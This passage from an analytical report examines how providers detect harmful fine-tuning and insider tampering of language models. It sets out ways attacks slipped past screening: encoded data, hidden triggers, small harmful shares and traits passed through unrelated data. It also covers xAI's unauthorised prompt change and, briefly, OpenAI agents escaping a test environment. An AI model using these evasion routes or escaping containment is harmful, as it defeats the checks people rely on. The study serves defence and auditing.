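or about 1.7 percentage points. The observed difference is 2 points, and a conventional 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to +5.3. One run can't separate these two models. With about 950 requests each, the same difference would be twice its standard error, which is roughly where statisticians start to take a difference seriously.

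Giving both models the same requests can make the comparison more precise without lengthening the test. The rates above correspond to about 13 harmful answers from the reference model and 20 from the fine-tuned one. Suppose 11 requests drew harmful answers from both models, nine from only the fine-tuned model, and two from only the reference model. The standard error of the difference then falls to about 1 point. Only the requests on which the models differed provide evidence about the change. If each of those had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as nine to two would still occur about 7 per cent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

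Sending each request to a model several times averages out the randomness of sampling, but doesn't show how much the result depends on chance during training. To measure that, the provider can retrain the model with new seeds. If it retrained the furniture shop's model five times and got rates of 4, 5, 6, 6 and 8 per cent, a rate of 6 per cent would be unremarkable for that job, even if it differed clearly from the reference model's. Five reruns are affordable for a small LoRA job, but would usually cost too much for the full post-training of a large model.

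Even a perfectly measured difference between the two models' behavior does not prove tampering. The harmless training in the table produced differences of more than 50 points.

### Jobs that passed, then failed

Customers have also reported inconsistent results from the providers' own checks. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described a dataset that passed and later failed. The customer was fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into step-by-step plans for analysing it, which seems harmless. The person who replied mentioned an update by OpenAI and advised waiting a day or two before retrying rejected jobs.

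The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* was stopped at the earlier stage, data screening, when OpenAI rejected the file for GPT-4.1 mini and several other models but accepted it for GPT-3.5. The customer had already run the file through OpenAI's public moderation model at an extremely sensitive setting, and the model had flagged nothing. Another user complained that a dataset was blocked a month after they had invested time and money in it.

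These anecdotes can't establish a failure rate, because customers whose jobs pass have no reason to post, nobody has counted the jobs that passed, and we have only the customers' word that their files were clean. The reports do suggest that the standard for passing can change. Chance could also explain some reversals, because a model whose true rate is at the threshold would fail about half the time even if the provider changed nothing. In the GPT-4.1 mini case, though, OpenAI's reply suggests that the company changed something.

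### Training that preserves refusals

A provider doesn't have to accept this much erosion. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses two remedies mathematically: mixing examples of safe behaviour into the customer's data, and keeping the model's weights close to their original values. OpenAI may already do something similar. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through its service, the resulting models complied with fewer harmful requests on average than the original. The researchers could not tell whether OpenAI had intervened during training or afterwards.

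Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data is simple but often only partly effective. When Qi and colleagues added 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-answer rate fell from 31.8 to 22.1 per cent, still well above the 5.5 per cent measured before fine-tuning. A short round of safety training afterwards may work better. Guo's team brought the harmful-answer rate of their damaged models back to zero with ten safety examples after training on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after training on 5,000.

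Constrained training interferes with the updates themselves. In the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, the software calculates two gradients at each step, one for the customer's task and one for a single example of a refusal. If the task's gradient would weaken refusals, the software removes the conflicting part and applies the rest:

g′ = g − UUᵀg

Here g is the task's gradient, arranged as a matrix, and the columns of U are the main directions of the refusal gradient. About ten directions were enough. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method cut the harmful-answer rate after training on database code from 28.5 per cent to zero, with almost no loss of skill at the task. Other methods reduced performance more. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, SafeLoRA, which adjusts a LoRA model after training to move it back towards its safety training, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on science questions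 from 74 per cent to 70 or less.

If methods like these removed the erosion caused by harmless data, any remaining drop in refusals would seem more suspicious, but the methods also hide the effects of harmful data. In Qi's tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 91.8 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with no safety data, against 31.8 per cent after fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca dataset. With safety examples mixed into both, the rates were 23.0 and 22.1 per cent. The 50 per cent threshold that had separated the two kinds of job would now pass both, and no other threshold would do much better.

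Zhang's method had a similar effect, except that the harmful job stood out because it did not lower the rate of harmful answers as the harmless jobs did. Mistral-7B started at 23.6 per cent. After constrained training on harmful data the rate was 24.0 per cent, so a comparison with the reference model would have revealed nothing. After constrained training on harmless maths or code it was only 1.8 or 4.2 per cent. An investigator could use this difference, but would need to know how the authorised training normally affects refusals, and the evidence so far covers one harmful dataset and three small models.

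How strongly a remaining drop suggests harm depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate. At its middle threshold, the hypothetical check in the first section caught 75 per cent of harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of harmless ones. If better training methods reduced these figures to 10 and 2 per cent, the ratio would rise from 3.75 to 5, making each alarm slightly stronger evidence of harm. Among 10,000 harmless jobs and 10 harmful ones, the provider would investigate about 200 false alarms instead of 2,000, but it would miss nine of the ten harmful jobs.

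## Which harmful fine-tunes passed the checks, and what did closer audits find?

Researchers have trained harmful models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and received them ready to use. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, reproduced eight such attacks from earlier research and made five harmless fine-tuned models for comparison. They tested whether an AI agent with access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning could tell the harmful fine-tuning jobs from the harmless ones.

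All 13 models were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The researchers could query all of them after training, so neither OpenAI's data screening nor its release check had stopped any of the jobs. The researchers included an attack only after confirming that it worked, so the eight attacks show what kinds of harmful job can pass, but not how many OpenAI stops.

### What the checks missed

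The attacks fall into six kinds:

- Individually harmless examples (two attacks): data screening found nothing wrong with any single example and missed what the examples taught together.
- Encoded content (two attacks): data screening could not read the harmful part of the file.
- A small harmful share (one attack): data screening missed harmful examples that made up 1 per cent of an otherwise ordinary file.
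- Behaviour behind a trigger (one attack): tests without the trigger found a model that behaved almost normally.
- Broad effects of narrow data (one attack): the file contained insecure computer code, and checks for violence, hate and similar content missed the emergent misalignment that such training can cause.
- Traits passed through unrelated data (one attack): the examples had no visible connection with the trait that the model acquired, so even a careful reader of the file would have missed it.

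Egler's team also ran the attackers' files through OpenAI's public Moderation API, which flagged nothing in most of them. It did flag examples in two files adapted from HelpSteer, a public collection of ordinary questions and helpful answers. The API flags 10.75 per cent of the original HelpSteer data, including a passage about what death is. One of the two was the file in which only 1 per cent of examples were harmful, and every example flagged in it was harmless. A provider that rejected this file because of the flags would have blocked an attack without detecting the harmful examples, and would also have rejected honest customers who used HelpSteer.

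One of the five harmless models was trained on HelpSteer, and OpenAI accepted that job too, which fits its apparent tolerance of some violating examples in a file. But its private screening may differ from its public classifier, so the 10.75 per cent is only a rough guide to what OpenAI tolerates.

Better classifiers would not solve the whole problem, because checks that judge one training example or one answer at a time are limited in principle when every sample is harmless by itself. Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed this in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), work from the UK AI Security Institute, and they recommend research on defences that consider many samples together. The auditing agent is such a defence, although Egler's eight attacks do not include the one that Davies and colleagues devised.

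### Harmful answers with and without elicitation

To confirm that an attack worked, Egler's team used targeted elicitation, which meant giving the model harmful requests under the condition that activates the attack. The requests came from HEx-PHI, a refusal benchmark with 330 requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The auditing agent later ran the same benchmark with and without this elicitation. The table shows the share of harmful answers recorded in one audit of each model.

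| Training | Base model | Ordinary benchmark | With targeted elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually harmless examples, first attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.0% | 84.0% |
| Individually harmless examples, second attack | GPT-4.1 | 0.7% | 31.3% |
| Encoded content, easier code | GPT-4.1 | not reported | 48.7% |
| Encoded content, harder code | GPT-4.1 | 14.3% | 34.7% |
| Small harmful share | GPT-4.1 | 2.3% | 51.0% |
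| Behaviour behind a trigger | GPT-4o | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| Broad effects of narrow data | GPT-4o | 11.0% | not reported |
| Traits passed through unrelated data | GPT-4.1 | 4.3% | not reported |
| Harmless: Alpaca | GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | not reported |
| Harmless: proteins and disease | GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | not reported |
| Harmless: texts in Kashmiri | GPT-4.1 | 7.0% | not reported |
| Harmless: HelpSteer | GPT-4o | 2.3% | not reported |
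| Harmless: insecure code for teaching | GPT-4o | 1.7% | not reported |

Asking in an unusual way does not by itself explain the high rates in the last column. The "small harmful share" model gave harmful answers to 51.0 per cent of the requests, while its reference model did so for 5.3 per cent under the same condition. For the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 84.0 per cent after the training and zero for the reference model.

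On the ordinary benchmark, the scores of the harmful and harmless models overlap. A provider that blocked every model above 8 per cent would block three of the seven harmful models with a reported rate and none of the five harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to about 6 per cent, as it would have to do to catch the model with the trigger as well, would also block three of the harmless models. The AUROC for these 12 scores, counting a tie as half, is 20.5 out of 35 pairs, or 0.59, which is not much better than chance.

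Comparing each model with its reference model doesn't help much. The original GPT-4.1 scored 5.3 per cent on the ordinary benchmark in the two audits that recorded its rate. After training, all three harmless models based on GPT-4.1 scored higher, while three of the four harmful ones with a reported rate scored lower. A developer that treated a higher score, which means fewer refusals, as a sign of tampering would have investigated all three harmless models and cleared three of the four harmful ones.

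Chance may explain some of these differences. With 330 requests, the standard error of the difference between 5.3 and 7.3 per cent is about 1.9 percentage points, so the harmless models may not have changed. Chance is a less likely explanation for the harmful model's 0.7 per cent, a gap of about three and a half standard errors. That model seems to have refused more often than the original unless someone met the attack's condition. As with the GPT-4o mini models that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned, OpenAI may have done something to restore refusals, which would remove the change an investigator would look for.

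These figures come from the agent's own reports, which contain mistakes. For example, the agent reported 172 test cases for the HelpSteer model, but the benchmark has 330.

### How the auditing agent works

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. Egler and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with written instructions and no further training. They did not use Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with encoded text or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, which an auditor of harmful models can't avoid. The instructions did not describe particular attacks, so that the agent would not depend on being told what to look for.

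With its full set of tools, the agent can:

- read the training examples one at a time;
- request a summary of the whole file, for which a cheaper model reads 100 examples at a time and copies out suspicious ones;
- send the same question to the reference model and the fine-tuned model, and compare the answers;
- run HEx-PHI on either model;
- run HEx-PHI under a condition of its own choosing, for example with a suspected trigger added to every request;
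- write and run short Python programs, which are mostly useful for encoding questions and decoding answers.

The agent can use the tools in any order and any number of times. It then writes a report and assigns a risk score from 0 to 10. The instructions define 0 to 2 as minimal risk and 9 to 10 as critical, meaning severe and systematic safety failures. The provider chooses a threshold and treats any job at or above it as an attack.

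In one audit of the model with a trigger, the agent noticed a recurring string in the training file and suspected that it mattered. It ran the benchmark and got a harmful-answer rate of 6.3 per cent without the string and 40.3 per cent with it, and it gave the job a score of 9. This is targeted elicitation, because the agent used the training file to guess what to test.

Two audits of the same model can produce different scores because the agent may read different examples or ask different questions. Egler's team therefore audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set.

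When the agent had access only to the data and the two models, an audit took about 24 turns and several minutes and cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tuning job in the study. Benchmarks and summaries add to the cost.

### Detection with different tools

The columns in the next table show the share of harmful audits that the agent flagged when the researchers allowed it to flag 0, 1 or 5 per cent of harmless audits.

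| What the agent could use | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions and ordinary benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions and elicited benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
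| Data, questions and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, elicited benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The first row is the closest test so far of whether running a refusal benchmark on a suspect model and its reference model can reveal tampering. The agent could run the benchmark on both models and read every answer, so it had more information than the rates alone. This may be why its AUROC of 0.761 is better than the 0.59 calculated above. It still missed four in five harmful audits at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and it caught one in 160 when no false positives were allowed.

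Questioning the models was even less useful when the agent had not seen the training data. Its scores then separated harmful from harmless models little better than chance (0.563), presumably because it had no reason to try the one condition that would have revealed the harm. Using the training data alone gave 0.849, higher than using the full set of tools.

Combining the data with the elicited benchmark made the largest difference at low false positive rates. With data and questions, the agent flagged 20.3 per cent of audits of harmful fine-tunes at a 1 per cent false positive rate. The ordinary benchmark raised this to 35.6 per cent and the elicited benchmark to 47.7 per cent. Refusals were much better evidence once the agent knew the conditions in which to test for them.

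With the full set of tools, the agent caught every attack at least some of the time. Some of its better results were on models trained on encoded content, where it learned the code from a few examples in the training file and used it to ask the model harmful questions. Egler and colleagues think language models gained this ability after the attack was first published in 2024. The agent had more trouble with the harder of the two codes because it had to keep track of word order over long passages. Detecting these attacks may be harder without reading the training file. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), a later method that trains an add-on to make a model describe its own learned behaviour, got a correct description from nine models trained on encoded content in only 7 to 28 per cent of raw answers.

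The summary tool exposed the small share of harmful examples, which an agent reading only a handful would probably miss. The agent did worst with traits passed through unrelated data. When it flagged the model trained this way, it had often found the wording of the training questions suspicious, then drawn out harmful answers by imitating that wording. In one audit it gave the model a 6, partly for faults it had also found in the reference model.

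Egler and colleagues caught more harmful fine-tunes by repeating the audit. In their super-agent approach, ten agents audit the same job separately, and another agent reads their conclusions, investigates further and gives the final score. With only data and questions, this approach detected the harm in 49.4 per cent of audits of harmful fine-tunes, with no false positives, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single agent with the same tools. Ten audits at $1 each, plus the final one, would cost about a tenth as much as the average training job.

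The choice of auditing model also mattered. With data and questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6 per cent of attacks at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 20.3 per cent. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, gave suitably low scores to harmless jobs but often failed to draw out the harmful behaviour. All three models are old by late-2026 standards. A more capable auditor would probably detect more attacks, though it might also criticise harmless models more, as Claude did.

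### How firm is 56.2 per cent?

In the main result, the agent with all tools caught the harmful model in 56.2 per cent of audits of such models, at a 1 per cent false positive rate. That rate is based on only 100 audits of harmless models, so it represents a single false alarm.

The threshold was 9. The agent caught 6.2 per cent of the 160 harmful audits when the researchers allowed no false positives, so if the scores were whole numbers, the table implies that ten harmful audits scored 10, while another 80 and one harmless audit scored 9. If that harmless audit had scored 8, the detection rate at zero false positives would have been 56.2 per cent instead of 6.2. If one more harmless audit had scored 9, only a threshold of 10 would have kept the false positive rate within 1 per cent, and the headline detection rate would have been 6.2 per cent.

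The last two rows of the table seem to illustrate this. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, adding Python raised detection from 4.2 to 56.2 per cent, but at 5 per cent it raised detection only from 59.5 to 60.1 per cent, and the AUROC didn't change. The 4.2 per cent figure is more likely due to a few audits of harmless fine-tunes with very high scores than to a general weakness of the agent without Python. Some of the figures also appear to be interpolated between thresholds (20.3 per cent of 160 is 32.5 audits), so a provider could not achieve exactly those rates with a fixed threshold.

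The 100 audits of harmless models are not independent, because they cover only five models, audited 20 times each. If they were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the false positive rate would run from about 0.025 to 5.4 per cent. Repeating an audit shows how much the agent's judgement of that model varies, but gives little evidence about how it would judge the next customer's model. Even if the agent regularly flagged 45 per cent of all harmless jobs, perhaps because they deal with medicine or computer security, a random sample of five would include none of those jobs about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

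Egler's team did not choose the five models at random and deliberately included difficult cases. The agent would find less to flag in a furniture shop's customer-service chats than in a file of insecure code, so the false positive rate on everyday fine-tuning jobs could be lower than 1 per cent, but five models are too few to tell.

The detection rate has a similar weakness because it averages eight equally weighted attacks and would change with a different selection. An agent that always caught four of the attacks and caught the other four one time in eight would also average 56 per cent, and an attacker who knew this would choose one of the four it usually missed. The researchers also picked the threshold using the same audits they used to calculate the rates, and a threshold picked that way often does somewhat worse on new cases.

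The results are also limited evidence about attackers who know that an agent will read their files. Egler and colleagues expect such attackers to use data that the agent can't interpret, or that distracts or misleads it. Their own attempts to distract the agent failed, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. They do not consider the agent ready for providers to use, because an attacker would still often get past it.

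### False alarms with real findings

Some harmless models received high scores for good reasons. In the published reports, Alpaca received a 2, HelpSteer a 3, Kashmiri a 4, and the protein and teaching-code models a 6 each. The harmful model trained on unrelated data also received a 6, and the one trained on insecure code to produce broad misbehaviour received an 8. The threshold of 9 would have missed both harmful models.

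The model trained on Kashmiri texts still refused harmful requests in English, German and French. When the agent asked in Kashmiri about bombs, poison and drugs, the model tried to answer but produced mostly gibberish. The protein model had learned from 5,000 examples to link protein sequences with diseases. Asked to assess a sequence for use as a weapon, it gave an analysis, whereas the original GPT-4.1 had refused. It also named diseases with great confidence for sequences it had never seen, which the agent counted as a risk of medical misinformation.

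The teaching-code model is the hardest to classify. Its training file contained insecure code, as did the file in one of the attacks, but every request gave a legitimate purpose for the code, such as a security course. Egler's team counted the model as harmless because earlier research had found that this kind of training data does not cause emergent misalignment. But the agent found that the model also wrote insecure code when an ordinary user asked for a contact form without mentioning a course. A provider might reasonably want to know that before releasing the model.

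Even a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, could raise an alarm. In one audit, the agent put a harmful request to the model in a simple code. The original GPT-4.1 decoded the request and refused, while the fine-tuned version answered it. Egler and colleagues conclude that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model, and they treat this as a limitation of how they framed the problem. The agent scores how dangerous a model is, but the researchers grade the agent on whether the training was an attack. A customer can make a model more dangerous by accident, and the score doesn't distinguish this from a deliberate attack.

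*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a different kind of false alarm. It describes an audit for poisoning that affects a model only on a particular task. The researchers ran the audit with three random seeds on 48 clean models, each made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a different task. It flagged one, two and one of the models in the three runs, which makes four false alarms in 144 audits, or 2.8 per cent. Three of the four came from the same model, which had learned to use the word "record" in nearly every answer on its task. The original model never used the word on that task, and the audit could not distinguish a harmless habit from planted content without information about what the customer had meant to teach.

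This set of harmless models is larger and more varied than Egler's, although the 48 models shared 1,000 training examples and the two audits test for different things. The results suggest that false alarms cluster on particular jobs. The affected customer's model would have failed all three times, so rerunning the audit would not have cleared it. A person who knew that the job was to describe records in a table might have cleared it quickly.

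### If one job in a thousand is malicious

Even if the 1 per cent is accurate, most of the agent's alarms would be false, because most customers are honest. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service by April 2024, less than a year after it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's guides do not give the share of malicious jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives 200,000 jobs and one in 1,000 is malicious. There would then be 200 malicious jobs and 199,800 harmless ones.

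At a detection rate of 56.2 per cent, the agent flags about 112 of the malicious jobs. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also flags 1,998 of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged job is malicious is therefore

112 / (112 + 1,998) ≈ 0.053,

or about 5 per cent. With the benchmark alone, detection at the same false positive rate is 19.4 per cent. The provider would then flag 39 malicious jobs along with the same 1,998 harmless ones, and a flag would be right about 2 per cent of the time.

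The result depends heavily on how common malicious jobs are:

| Share of jobs that are malicious | Flags that are right, all tools | Flags that are right, benchmark only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

How often the agent's flags are right depends just as heavily on the false positive rate, which the study could measure only roughly. If one job in 1,000 were malicious and the false positive rate were 5.4 per cent, the top of the confidence interval, 1 per cent of flags would be right. At 0.025 per cent, the bottom of the interval, 69 per cent would be right.

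Before the audit, the odds that a given job was malicious were about 1 to 1,000. A flag from the audit multiplies those odds by 56, the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate, while a flag from the benchmark alone multiplies them by 19. A job flagged by the audit therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of being malicious, which is a poor reason to block a customer but may justify a closer look. By investigating only the flagged jobs, the provider would examine about 2,100 instead of 200,000 and could find more than half of all the malicious jobs.

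The second review would have to work differently from the first. If the agent flags the protein model because it does answer questions about weapons, another agent with the same instructions will probably find the same thing. A reviewer could instead ask the customer what the model is for, or check whether other jobs from the same account look odd. The super-agent may provide part of this second review, since its final auditor has to settle disagreements among the first ten, but Egler's team tested it on the same five harmless models.

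Suppose one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is malicious and an agent detects 56.2 per cent of attacks. For half the jobs it flags to be malicious, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.056 per cent, or one harmless job in 1,800. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no higher than that, researchers would have to audit about 5,300 different harmless jobs without a false alarm.

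## What changes when the person tampering works for the developer?

Egler and colleagues tested their auditing agent in conditions that favour the provider, which holds the training file, chooses the tests and keeps a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. An employee who tampers with the developer's own model may have access to all three. But the developer can examine its own model far more thoroughly than it would examine one customer's.

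### Customer and insider compared

The insider column describes what is possible. Few employees would have all of these advantages at once.

| | Customer | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Control over data | Writes the whole file, but the provider can read every line | May reach only part of the data, but can learn how the developer filters it |
| Knowledge of the tests | Sees the names of the categories and a pass or fail | May know the prompts and the thresholds |
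| Influence over the tests | None, beyond submitting another job | Ranges from none to a say in which tests run and what counts as a pass |
| Likely goal | A model that answers requests the provider's model refuses | A disposition that serves someone, with refusals left as they were |
| Size of the training run | Ten examples to many thousands | The post-training of a large model, in which the planted part may be tiny |
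| Evidence left behind | The file, the account, and the model before and after | Access logs, code changes, data records and checkpoints, if the insider can't alter them |

How useful refusals are as evidence depends mostly on the tamperer's goal. A malicious customer usually wants harmful answers, but an employee may be able to get those without tampering. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, researchers who evaluate models often work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public versions. Someone with access to such a variant gains little by weakening refusals in the released model, and risks drawing attention. Someone who wants the released model to favour a shipping company has no reason to change its refusals. But an employee with a grievance might want the public model to misbehave openly,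 and a refusal benchmark could well catch that.

The size of the run affects how easily a reviewer would come across the planted data. Suppose someone adds 250 bad examples. If they make up half of a 500-example file, a reviewer who reads ten examples at random will almost certainly see at least one. If they sit among a million post-training examples, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has only a 22 per cent chance of seeing any. Software could read the whole million, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless example in 1,000, it would bury the 250 bad ones among about 1,000 false alarms. (Whether so few examples would still change the model is a separate question.)

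The last row of the table depends on the developer's record-keeping. A customer can't edit the provider's copy of an uploaded file, but an employee may administer the systems that hold the evidence. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend tamper-proof logging, auditable records of training data, strict access controls and insider threat programmes.

### An unauthorised change at xAI

xAI, Grok's developer, has acknowledged a case in which someone got round its internal review, although the change involved no training. It concerned the system prompt, a block of instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation. In a post that Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reproduces, xAI said that the unauthorised modification took place at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, and affected the version of Grok that replies to users on X.

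Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and the problem was over within a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said a prompt change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policies. Whoever made the change had bypassed the review process. xAI did not name the person, or explain how they had such access and why nobody caught the change at first. It promised to stop "xAI employees" from altering the prompt without review, which suggests that the change came from inside. This was xAI's second such explanation in three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly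 censored some sources.

The company began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could inspect every change. It also promised additional checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to problems that its automated systems miss. None of these remedies tests what the model refuses, which is reasonable because the tampering did not alter the model's weights.

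The case is weak evidence about how long a careful insider would go unnoticed, because Grok repeated the planted message to people who had asked about something else. A prompt telling it to slightly bias a few answers might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Even after the unauthorised change was confirmed, its other effects were hard to identify. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and when The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

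A tampered prompt is also easier to repair than a tampered model. xAI only needed to restore the old text, whereas a developer removing a trained disposition would have to train the model further, or go back to a checkpoint from before the tampering and repeat the work done since.

### The reference problem

Anyone with the last approved version of a prompt can compare it with the current one line by line. For a customer's fine-tuned model, the provider has a baseline that is almost as good, a finished, safety-trained model that differs from the customer's by one training job. A developer has no equally clean baseline for its own post-training, because the model learns most of its refusals during that stage.

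Comparing the finished model with the pre-trained one does little to reveal tampering. Suppose the pre-trained model complies with 85 of 100 harmful requests, post-training without tampering would have reduced that to 3, and tampering leaves it at 6. The developer sees a drop from 85 to 6, which looks like successful safety training, and cannot observe the 3.

The previous release behaves more like the new model, but its pre-training data, its training methods and what the developer wants it to refuse may differ. A checkpoint from partway through the same post-training shares more with the finished model. But refusals are still changing at that point, and if the tampering happened earlier, the checkpoint contains it too.

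OpenAI changed its policy on refusals when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), its earlier models had learned to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This works for openly malicious requests but badly for dual-use ones, where the same information could serve a harmless or harmful purpose. GPT-5's training focused on the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The reward penalised answers that broke OpenAI's safety policies, more heavily for more serious violations, and favoured more helpful answers among the safe ones. A refusal could also earn a reward for helpfulness if it included an explanation and offered a safe alternative.

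OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the difference with a request for detailed calculations for igniting a firework display. The older model, o3, treated the request as innocent and supplied everything. GPT-5 declined to give the specifics, referred the user to professional standards and manufacturers' manuals, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. But on a request that o3 would have refused outright, GPT-5 might give a safe, general answer.

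Suppose a developer deliberately trains a model to refuse fewer dual-use requests and answer more of them safely. Of 100 such requests, the earlier, refusal-trained model refuses 40, answers 45 safely and gives unsafe detail in 15. Its successor refuses 10, answers 85 safely and gives unsafe detail in 5. If a refusal benchmark counts every answer as compliance, the compliance rate rises from 60 to 90 per cent, which looks like severe safety erosion. If it counts only unsafe detail, the unsafe rate falls from 15 to 5 per cent. The developer intended both changes, and neither suggests tampering.

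OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning version was safer and more helpful than o3, and that its remaining unsafe answers were less severe. Suppose an employee had also weakened the model's refusals on one subject in the same release. An investigator comparing GPT-5 with o3 would have had to find that change among thousands of authorised ones. Scoring harmful content instead of refusals would help, but it would not separate the effects of the employee's change from those of the new model and training method.

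OpenAI had a similar problem when it measured its own method, because o3 and GPT-5 differ in more than their safety training. According to its GPT-5 documentation, it therefore ran controlled experiments as well as comparing the two products. A developer that suspects tampering can do the same by training two versions from the same starting point, one with the suspect data and one without. The second version then serves as the missing reference model. But the developer must already suspect particular data, and a benchmark score alone does not show which data to suspect.

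### The developer's advantages

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) argues that defenders have structural advantages. Banerjee aims to preserve a model's integrity, meaning that nobody can make unauthorised or secret edits to its weights, training data or training infrastructure. Under this definition, the developer can look for tampering by comparing the data it approved with the data the training run used, without deciding how often the model ought to refuse.

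A common way to detect changes to an approved file is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the developer records the hash at approval and calculates it again when training starts, a mismatch shows that someone has changed the file. A match shows only that the file is the one the reviewers saw. The hashes will still match if the reviewers approved bad data, whether by mistake or because one of them was the insider.

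Checkpoints help to date a change. Suppose a developer finds a suspicious behaviour in the finished model and has 64 checkpoints from the run. The developer tests one near the middle, then searches the earlier checkpoints if the behaviour is present and the later ones if it is not. Repeating this finds the first affected checkpoint in six tests, provided the behaviour stayed once it appeared. Investigators can then concentrate on the data and code that entered the run just before that checkpoint. They need a test that brings out the behaviour, since a general refusal benchmark would pick up authorised changes throughout the run.

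Once investigators have a suspect batch of data, they can restart from the checkpoint before it and train again without that batch, which takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. They would have to do this several times, because the random seed alone can shift the result. A consistent difference between the reruns with and without the batch would show how the data affected the model. They would still need access logs and interviews to find out who added the batch and why.

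The developer also has far fewer models to examine. Auditing each of the 200,000 customer jobs in the previous section's example at $1 apiece would cost $200,000. A developer with ten releases a year could spend $20,000 on each for the same total. It could also tolerate a higher rate of false alarms. If an audit wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models, the provider would have about 40,000 harmless jobs to investigate, compared with two releases for the developer. But with so few clean releases to test the audit on, the developer could hardly measure its false positive rate.

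Paying for more audits helps less if they all have the same blind spot, since even a thousand audits will find nothing if none of them meets the activation condition. Models other than the ten releases also need attention. Transformer points out that internally deployed models increasingly shape and monitor the development of their successors, so a loyalty planted in a model that never reaches the public could still do harm.

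A developer can share some of these advantages with outsiders, which is useful if the suspect is an executive. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

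Apollo's assignment comes closest to the problem of planted loyalties. Its team of six will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Among other claims, it will test whether training did not encourage such behaviour, and it will see relevant training data and records of interventions in training. Those records could expose an accidental incentive, and also a deliberate change if it was logged.

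Its independence has limits. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined an attestation, so readers would at least know where to be suspicious.

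### What developers check during training

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content. OpenAI has since published a good deal about how it supervises training. Most of this material concerns reinforcement learning, which reinforcement fine-tuning also uses.

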